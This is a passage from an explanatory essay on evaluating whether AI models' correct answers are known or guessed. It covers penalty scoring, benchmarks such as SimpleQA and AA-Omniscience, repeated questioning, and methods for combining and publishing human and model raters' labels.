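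Wei and colleagues read 300 of the labelled responses and disagreed with the grading model about only two. This shows that the model applied the labels well, but a response labelled "correct" may still be a guess, because the grading instructions explicitly permit guessing. For a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, a response that gives both names and adds "I'm not sure and would have to double check" counts as correct.

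The researchers also measured calibration in two ways. First, they asked four OpenAI models for their best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. The models were more often right when they stated higher confidence, but they consistently overstated it. Second, the researchers asked each question 100 times and checked whether a model's most frequent answer was right. All four models were more accurate when they repeated an answer more often. o1-preview was the best calibrated. Its accuracy roughly matched how often it repeated an answer, so an answer it gave in 30 of 100 attempts had about a 30% chance of being right.

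Low confidence and low frequency can be reasons to doubt an answer. But calibration compares confidence with correctness, so a model that was overconfident in a guess that happened to be right would look better calibrated on that question than one that gave the same answer and admitted its doubts.

### How large the penalty should be

A model has little reason to decline if its score depends only on how many answers are right. Wei and colleagues' main summary score, the F-score, also takes into account the share of attempted questions that the model got right. With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n not attempted, it is

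F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

The paper points out that a model can always raise its expected F-score by guessing when it is at least 50% sure. Less certain guesses can also raise it, because one more attempt helps whenever the chance of being right exceeds c / (2c + 2i + n + 1), which is about half the current F-score. GPT-4o's F-score was 38.4%, so any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right would have raised its expected score.

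A direct penalty for errors allows the researcher to choose the threshold. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and an error loses L points. If the system's answer has probability q of being right, its expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q)L

This is above zero only when q is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the researcher should therefore set

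L = t / (1 − t)

At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A system that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 70% sure can expect −0.2 points and should decline.

| Points lost for an error | Answering pays when confidence is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

If wrong answers lose no points, every guess is worth making. On four-option questions, taking off one-third of a point for each wrong answer makes blind guesses average zero, so this penalty is another form of the correction for chance.

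This rule assumes that the system knows the penalty and judges its own confidence accurately. Suppose the loss is 3 and a system assigns 80% confidence to answers that are right only 60% of the time. At 80% confidence the expected gain is 0.2 points per answer, so the system will answer, but it will lose an average of 0.6 points each time. A poor score could therefore come from bad calibration rather than a willingness to guess.

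Choosing the threshold also means deciding how much an error matters, so the threshold does not define knowledge. A system that is 80% sure should answer when the loss for a wrong answer is 3 and decline when it is 9, although its knowledge is the same in both cases.

### AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, applied a penalty of 1 point to a harder set of questions. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Their original test had 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, which an automated system based on GPT-5 had written from authoritative sources. Models had to answer from memory, without searching the web. Their score was

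100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

with nothing gained or lost for a partially correct answer or for declining. The score ranges from −100 to 100, and a model that gets as many answers right as wrong scores 0.

The instructions tell models that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer, but they don't state the penalty. A cautious model might decline to answer at 60% confidence, even though answering would raise its expected score.

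In the first results, from 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. GPT-5 at its high setting tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right. Jackson and colleagues call this 81% the hallucination rate. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right but gave fewer wrong answers, and it had the highest score, 4.8.

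Scores have since risen a lot, even though a new version of the test, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Carbon's hallucination rate is only 11%, which, given its score, implies it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong.

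The choice of penalty decides which of these two models looks better:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | About 59% | 68% |
| Incorrect | About 5% | About 22% |
| Partially correct or declined | About 37% | About 10% |
| Score with no penalty | 59 | 68 |
| Score with a loss of 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a loss of 3 | About 45 | About 2 |

The last row uses the models' answers unchanged. Fable might have declined more often if the instructions had included a loss of 3 points.

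Fable attempted many more questions, but the scores can't show whether its extra correct answers were lucky guesses. Fable may know more and also be more willing to guess, and a known answer and a lucky guess earn the same point. The hallucination rate can't separate the two either, because it covers only the questions that the model didn't get right.

A low hallucination rate doesn't show wide knowledge either. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 4%, but isn't among the top three on the overall score, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a broader index that counts accuracy and the hallucination rate as separate components, so a model that declined every question would get full marks for its hallucination rate and none for accuracy.

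These tests still depend on judgements about wording, but a language model makes them instead of a rater. In one example from the AA-Omniscience grading instructions, the question is who proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in epistemology. The response states that the model doesn't know, but that the proposer could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The reference answer is Ginet, and the instructions label the response "not attempted". SimpleQA's grader would probably label it "incorrect", because its instructions give that label to a similar list of hedged alternatives. If so, the response would lose a point under SimpleQA's instructions but not under AA-Omniscience's.

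### Asking again

Repeating questions can pick out individual guesses. The system that got 70 of 100 four-option questions right knew 60 of the answers and got the other 10 by blind guessing. If a researcher shuffles the options and asks those 70 questions again, the system should get the 60 known ones right but, guessing blindly again, miss seven or eight of the other 10. After a third round, fewer than one lucky guess should remain on average.

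Repeating a question won't separate known answers from guesses so cleanly in real systems. A system may slip on a question it usually gets right, so one failure doesn't prove that the first answer was a guess. It may also repeat its guesses. If it always picks the first option when unsure, it will give the same answer each time the question is repeated unchanged.

Repeated questioning is also harder to interpret when the correct answer changes over time. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. Asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several chatbots correctly answered 2025, when England's women won the European Championship, on some days and 2022 on others. That inconsistency is a reason to distrust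 even the correct answers, but it doesn't prove random guessing, because a chatbot may have found an old web page one day and a newer one the next.

Rephrasing can expose habits that plain repetition misses. AA-Symmetry, a test that Artificial Analysis uses for models that make decisions, checks whether a decision holds when the options move, when their wording changes or when the question is negated. If the right option appears once in each of four positions, a system that always picks the first option will be right only once. A system that picks the longest option will choose the same one in every position, but may switch when the options are reworded. A system that tends to agree will say yes both to "Did the treaty come before the war?" and to "Did the treaty come after the war?"

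A stable answer can still come from a mistake, as with the eigenvalue count. Full Fact found a simpler case, in which Gemini reported on 4 August that 12,210 migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. It had apparently taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals. The arithmetic was right, but the result included people who arrived on 1 August. If nobody had arrived that day, the same method would have given the correct figure by luck, however often someone asked or reworded the question.

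Asking about a different period could expose the flaw, because the extra day would change the answer whenever someone had arrived on it. Unlike rephrasing, this also changes the correct answer. Fierro and colleagues likewise tested what a model accepted besides the platypus fact itself.

However, the researcher has to think of the right change. GPT-5.2 solved fewer grid puzzles when Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with other symbols. Rewording the instructions while keeping the digits might not have revealed its dependence on digits. A system that passes every variation may still be using a shortcut that nobody thought to test.

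### One correct answer

These tests can cover thousands of questions, and fluent explanations don't affect the results if only the answers are scored. The tests may also use information that raters don't have, such as the models' own probabilities. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than laypeople did.

What the tests can show about a single correct answer depends on the question. SimpleQA asks for the full name of the woman whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. If a model answers "Akiko Kumahira" in 100 out of 100 attempts and under several wordings of the question, it has almost certainly learned the name rather than hit on it by chance. It could have learned the name from an unreliable page that happened to be right, but most people would probably still hesitate to call the answer a guess.

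The violin question is harder because there are only two possible directions. A model could answer "down" every time because it confuses frequency with amplitude. To test for that, a researcher could ask about a change that lowers the amplitude but hardly affects the frequency, such as a little more friction. If the model again answered "down", it would probably be confusing the two.

Passing that test and others like it would show that the model can usually answer such questions, but it might still have used the bad argument on the original one. Whether its original answer counts as known then depends on the definition. If the system only has to answer related questions correctly too, the test results are enough to label the answer. If the answer must also have sound grounds, someone has to examine the argument, and even an expert may not be able to tell whether the model used it.

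## How protocols settle or record disagreement

When a label depends on judging an argument, two raters may choose different labels. Researchers then need a way to combine the labels, and the best way depends on why the raters disagree.

| Why raters disagree | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A rater contradicts their own earlier labels or fails easy check items | Repeat some answers, plant some with known labels, and drop careless raters |
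| Missing expertise | Experts agree with one another but not with non-experts | Use experts, or give their labels more weight |
| Unclear instructions | Raters give different accounts of what a label means | Try the instructions on a small sample and rewrite them |
| Insufficient evidence | Experts who apply the same definition still disagree or say they are unsure | Show more attempts or related answers, and let raters say they can't tell |
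| Different concepts of knowledge | Raters accept the same facts but disagree about whether the system knew | Define "known", or report results separately for each definition |

A remedy for one cause of disagreement may not work for another. Adding raters averages out careless mistakes, but if most raters can't see a flaw, adding more like them only makes the wrong majority larger. Longer instructions don't always help either. Kumar and colleagues cite research showing that crowdworkers, people paid online for short tasks, tend not to read complex guidelines, so extra detail doesn't make them more reliable.

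Asking raters for a one-sentence reason can reveal why they chose a label. Suppose two raters both label the violin answer "known". One writes that the explanation is sound, so they missed the switch from frequency to amplitude. The other writes that the explanation is wrong but the model got the direction right, so they saw the flaw and have a different standard for knowing.

### Majority vote and adjudication

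The simplest way to combine labels is to take the one most raters chose. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, object that this treats all raters as equally good. If several novices make the same mistake about an item, they will outvote the only expert.

Suppose 80% of a model's correct answers are known and 20% are lucky guesses. An expert recognises 90% of the known answers and 80% of the guesses. Two novices each recognise 90% of the known answers but only 30% of the guesses. For one answer, the expert says "guessed" and both novices say "known".

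The majority label is "known". To find out how likely that is to be right, multiply the share of answers of each kind by the chance that each rater would give the label they gave:

known: 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0648

guessed: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0784

The probability that the answer is a guess is 0.0784 / (0.0784 + 0.0648), or about 55%, even though two of the three raters called it known.

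The expert's label is such strong evidence because the expert says "guessed" for 80% of guesses and only 10% of known answers. The novices say "known" for 70% of guesses and 90% of known answers, so their "known" is weak evidence. A "guessed" from a novice would be more informative, since novices say it three times as often for guesses as for known answers.

Many protocols use adjudication, in which discussion or a further rater settles disagreements. To save the expert's time, a researcher might have the two novices label every answer and send the expert only those they disagree about. But both novices would call the same 49% of the guesses known, so the expert would never see those guesses.

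The table shows what each method would produce on average for 100 correct answers, if the raters err independently.

| Method | Guesses caught, out of 20 | Known answers called guesses, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the three raters | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Novices first, with the expert settling disagreements | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| The more probable label, calculated as above | 16 | 8 |
| Unanimous labels only | 1.4 | 0.1 |

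The first two rows are the same because the expert's casting vote always creates a majority. In the third row, the expert's label is always the more probable one, and the novices' labels only change how probable it is. When the expert says "guessed", the probability of a guess ranges from 55% if both novices disagree with the expert to 95% if both agree.

Keeping only unanimous labels discards 38 of the 100 answers, including nearly 17 of the 20 guesses. Researchers who drop contested answers may therefore lose most of the guesses they are trying to identify.

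A group can also discuss an answer until it reaches a consensus, as the ConceptARC team did. This works best when one rater can point to something the others overlooked. But raters may defer to a senior or persuasive colleague, and the consensus label will look the same in either case.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The worked example took the raters' accuracy as given. Researchers can measure it with planted answers whose origin they know, or estimate it from the labels themselves. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to do the latter for patient records, where doctors may record different facts and nobody can look up the true ones. Applied to lucky guesses, it works like this:

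1. Give each answer a provisional label, such as the majority's.
2. Estimate how often each rater says "known" and "guessed" for answers of each kind.
3. Use those rates, and the estimated share of guesses, to recalculate the probability that each answer was a guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities, until the numbers settle.

When raters choose between "known" and "guessed", estimating their accuracy from their labels alone takes at least three raters. Two raters' labels provide only three independent numbers, but there are five to estimate: the share of guesses, and each rater's accuracy on known answers and on guessed ones.

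In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) used a model to estimate the probability that each item's label was right. Crowdworkers had labeled the meanings of words in sentences, with up to 25 labels per sentence. Most of the resulting labels had a high estimated probability of being right, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. Because the model gives a probability for each item, rather than one agreement coefficient for the whole set, researchers can see which items need another look.

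According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), the method outperforms majority voting when raters have different patterns of error. It can also use labels from biased raters. If a rater calls almost every answer known but is nearly always right when they say "guessed", the method gives their "guessed" labels heavy weight.

The method assumes that each answer has one true label, which is a problem if raters have different concepts of knowledge. A philosopher who thinks that no language model knows anything will label every answer "guessed". Because this label doesn't depend on the answer, the method gives it no weight. That is right for a rater who clicks the same button without reading, but it also discards the philosopher's considered view.

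### When raters share a cue

The 55% calculation and Dawid and Skene's method both assume that raters err independently. This means that one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, either among lucky guesses or among known answers. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this the method's key assumption.

Raters' errors are often not independent. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists' labels match more often on easy cases, because nearly all radiologists will recognise an advanced cancer. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a project to mark names in text in which several annotators missed the same hard-to-identify names.

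In the worked example, suppose both novices judge by confident wording and always give the same label. The second label then adds no information, and the probability of a guess is 61%, instead of the 55% calculated by treating the labels as independent. The difference grows with the number of novices. If ten novices said "known", treating their labels as independent would lower the estimate to 14%, but it should still be 61% if all ten followed the same cue.

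Estimating accuracy from the labels makes this worse. When two novices always agree, the best-fitting estimate is that they are never wrong, so every disagreement counts as the expert's mistake. If the expert's errors are unrelated to the cue, the estimate will be that the expert recognises about 40% of guesses, when the true figure is 80%. The final labels will all match the novices'.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* describes an extension that allows for some answers being harder than others. The probability that a rater labels an answer correctly is

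1 / (1 + e^(−ab))

where a is the rater's ability and b is how easy the answer is. A rater with an ability of 2 will be right 88% of the time when b is 1, and 55% of the time when b is 0.1. But this doesn't solve the problem of a cue that misleads only novices. For any one answer, the formula puts all raters with positive ability on the same side of 50%, so it can't describe a case where the expert is usually right and otherwise competent novices are usually wrong.

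Researchers can preserve an expert's influence by setting a prior on each rater's accuracy, as Raykar and colleagues allow. They shouldn't assume the expert is always right, because each of the expert's mistakes would then count against raters who answered correctly. Planting confidently worded guesses is a better way to estimate accuracy, because it shows directly how often the wording misleads each rater.

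### One label or all of them

People often need a single label for each answer, either to decide whether to keep it as training data or to find out which of two models guesses more. If the instructions define "known" precisely, only one label is right, and a dissenting label is a mistake rather than a view worth preserving.

When researchers publish only the final label, a two-to-one split looks the same as a unanimous verdict, and readers can't tell whether the outvoted rater was the only expert. Readers who prefer another definition of knowledge also can't use it to recalculate the results.

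A researcher doesn't always have to choose one label for each answer. In the worked example, adding up each answer's probability of being a guess gives 20 guesses per 100 correct answers, which is the true number. Counting majority labels gives about 11, and counting the more probable label for each answer gives 24. The advantage of adding probabilities depends on having the right accuracy rates for the raters.

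The share of raters who chose a label can differ from the probability that the label is right. In the example, one rater in three said "guessed", but the probability that the answer was guessed was 55%. Publishing only the shares would record the disagreement but not how reliable each rater was.

The best policy is usually to publish every rater's label, along with a combined label for people who need one. Keeping the individual labels takes almost no extra work once the raters have finished. If raters disagree about what knowledge is, a combined label is misleading, and separate totals for each definition are better.

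### Two levels or five

The number of available labels affects how much raters disagree. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, studied Minerva-7B, a small language model trained on equal amounts of Italian and English text, plus some code. The model often accepted falsehoods in questions, such as one asking which city has the Leaning Tower of Venice. The researchers took 25 prompts where it had accepted a false name even though they could detect the true one in its internal activity. They suppressed the signal for the false name and had the model answer again.

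Two people then judged whether this had corrected the answer, not whether the model knew the answer. They chose from five labels: corrected, partially corrected, unchanged, degraded and already correct. The researchers also calculated agreement with the labels reduced to two, corrected and not corrected. In an earlier round, one of the two raters was a language model.

| Raters | Kappa, two levels | Kappa, five levels |
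|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| A human and a language model | 0.76 | 0.42 |

One sentence in the paper gives 0.45 instead of 0.54 for the two humans. The abstract and the results both give 0.54, which also fits the raw agreement of 68% and the frequencies of the final labels.

The human raters disagreed about eight of the 25 answers on the five-level scale, but about only four when the five levels were merged into two. The other four disagreements were between labels that both meant "not corrected". Davide and Collovà concluded that the finer distinctions were unreliable and based their results on the two-level version. A study of lucky guesses could likewise collect detailed labels, then check that raters agree on the distinction its main result depends on.

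Replacing the language model with a person lowered agreement on the two-level scale and raised it on the five-level scale. The researchers point out that the model had never chosen two of the five labels, "degraded" and "already correct". This plausibly explains its low agreement on the five-level scale, but the changes are too small to prove much, because with 25 answers, kappas of 0.76 and 0.68 mean about 22 and 21 matching labels. The researchers also renamed a label that raters had misread, which may have helped raise agreement on the five-level scale.

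Their main result was the same in both rounds. Suppressing the false name corrected 11 answers, while suppressing a random signal corrected none.

### Language models as raters

Language models are cheaper than experts, and on some tasks they agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, the median weighted kappa was 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts, compared with 0.58 between experts. The model also tended to agree with the experts on the questions where the experts agreed with one another, which was much less true of crowdworkers.

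The comparison slightly favours the model. Each expert was compared with another individual expert, but the model was compared with the median of three experts' ratings, which is less affected by a single unusual rating.

In *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), three financial analysts labelled each of 1,200 model responses to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance as "Correct", "Incorrect" or "Not Sure". They were unanimous on 54%. The researchers dropped the 13% that had no consensus or a consensus of "Not Sure", then measured how well several models agreed with the analysts on the rest. They found that a model's reliability as a rater depends on whether it can answer the question itself.

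| GPT-4o's own answer to the question | Agreement without a reference answer | Agreement with a human-written reference |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Wrong | 0.21 | 0.67 |

A good reference answer largely solved the problem when raters judged whether responses were right. But a lucky guess also matches the reference, so a match doesn't show whether the answer was known or guessed. In the study by Yeadon and colleagues, seeing the correct answer didn't help models find errors behind right answers. A marking scheme also didn't stop o3-mini from overrating its own olympiad proofs.

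These judges are old, and current models can answer many more questions. But current models could still be poor raters of answers to questions at the limit of their ability, and experts are also hardest to find for those questions.

### When human raters hardly agree

Comparing a model with a human rater is informative only if the human's labels are reliable. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tested this with seven raters: a non-expert, a professional annotation team and five language models. They labelled 90 astronomy research questions as answered, partly addressed, raised but not resolved, or ignored by later papers.

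| Raters compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| The non-expert and the professional team | 0.17 |
| The professional team and each model | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| The non-expert and each model | −0.03 to 0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 |

If Mao had measured only how well the two newest models agreed, the labels would have looked far more reliable. Agreement alone can't show whether the models were following the same cues or were right where the humans were wrong.

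Two models can also show high agreement simply because both rarely use one of the labels. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had a kappa of 0.71, but they labelled only two and four of the 90 questions "answered", respectively, while GPT-4.1 gave that label to 25. Mao therefore recommends publishing how often each judge uses each label.

Mao blames the disagreement on how the labels are defined and proposes measuring agreement between humans before validating any judge, human or model. The next version would have fewer labels, with criteria that raters can check.

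The proposal is sensible, but the result doesn't show that the definitions were the main problem. The human comparison was between a non-expert and a professional team, so missing expertise could also explain the disagreement. The non-expert said that later papers had ignored nine of the questions, while the professionals said this of 24. A second professional team would help separate the two explanations, because agreement between the teams would show that experts can use the definitions. With only 90 questions, the 95% interval for the kappa between the non-expert and the professionals runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.32, so there is no clear evidence that any model agreed with the professionals better than the non-expert did.

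Mao also tested GPT-4.1 without human labels by giving it papers that the search had found for a different question. In 20% of cases, it still classified later work as having engaged with the original question, compared with 74% when it was given the right papers. Researchers could test judges of lucky guesses similarly by attaching an explanation from an unrelated question to a correct answer. A judge who still labels the answer "known" is not checking whether the explanation supports it.

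The labels' names evidently influenced some of GPT-4.1's choices too. Its choices agreed almost perfectly when Mao repeated the same instructions (kappa of 0.91 to 0.95), but only moderately when Mao replaced the names with neutral codes and kept the definitions (0.57).

Some results can be useful even when agreement is low. Mao found that three model judges gave the same result for most comparisons between question-writing systems. The exceptions were ties, where a judge never used the relevant label for either system. A study might therefore show that one AI system guesses more often than another even if raters disagree about how often each one guesses. The comparison could still be wrong if all the raters shared a bias, such as a preference for one system's style.

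### What to publish

A published protocol should let readers see what the raters were asked, what they saw and what they thought before anyone influenced them. For the violin answer, a record might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Question asked | "Does the written argument support the answer?" |
| Evidence shown | Final answer, rationale and reference answer, but no reasoning trace |
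| Raters' expertise | One physicist and two people with no training in physics |
| Labels before discussion | Physicist: no. Others: yes, yes |
| Final label and reason | No, because the argument is about amplitude and the question is about frequency |
| "Unable to tell" | Offered, but nobody chose it |

The exact question matters because "no" here means only that the argument is unsound. The model may still have had better grounds than it wrote down. The list of evidence shows whether raters could have detected them, for example from a reasoning trace or answers to related questions.

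Only labels assigned before raters discuss them are suitable for measuring agreement between independent raters. Davide and Collovà reported the level of agreement before discussion, and released the original labels and the three rules they later used to settle disagreements.

Without an "unable to tell" option, raters who can't tell whether the model knew or guessed its answer have to pick one anyway. Raters who choose this option should say why. If they don't know enough physics, for example, the item should go to another rater, but if the text doesn't show how the model got its answer, more evidence should be collected.

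Researchers should publish the cases where raters can't tell whether an answer was known or guessed, instead of dropping them or assigning them the more common label. If raters call 10 of 100 correct answers guesses and can't tell for another 15, between 10% and 25% of the correct answers were guesses, assuming the other labels are right.
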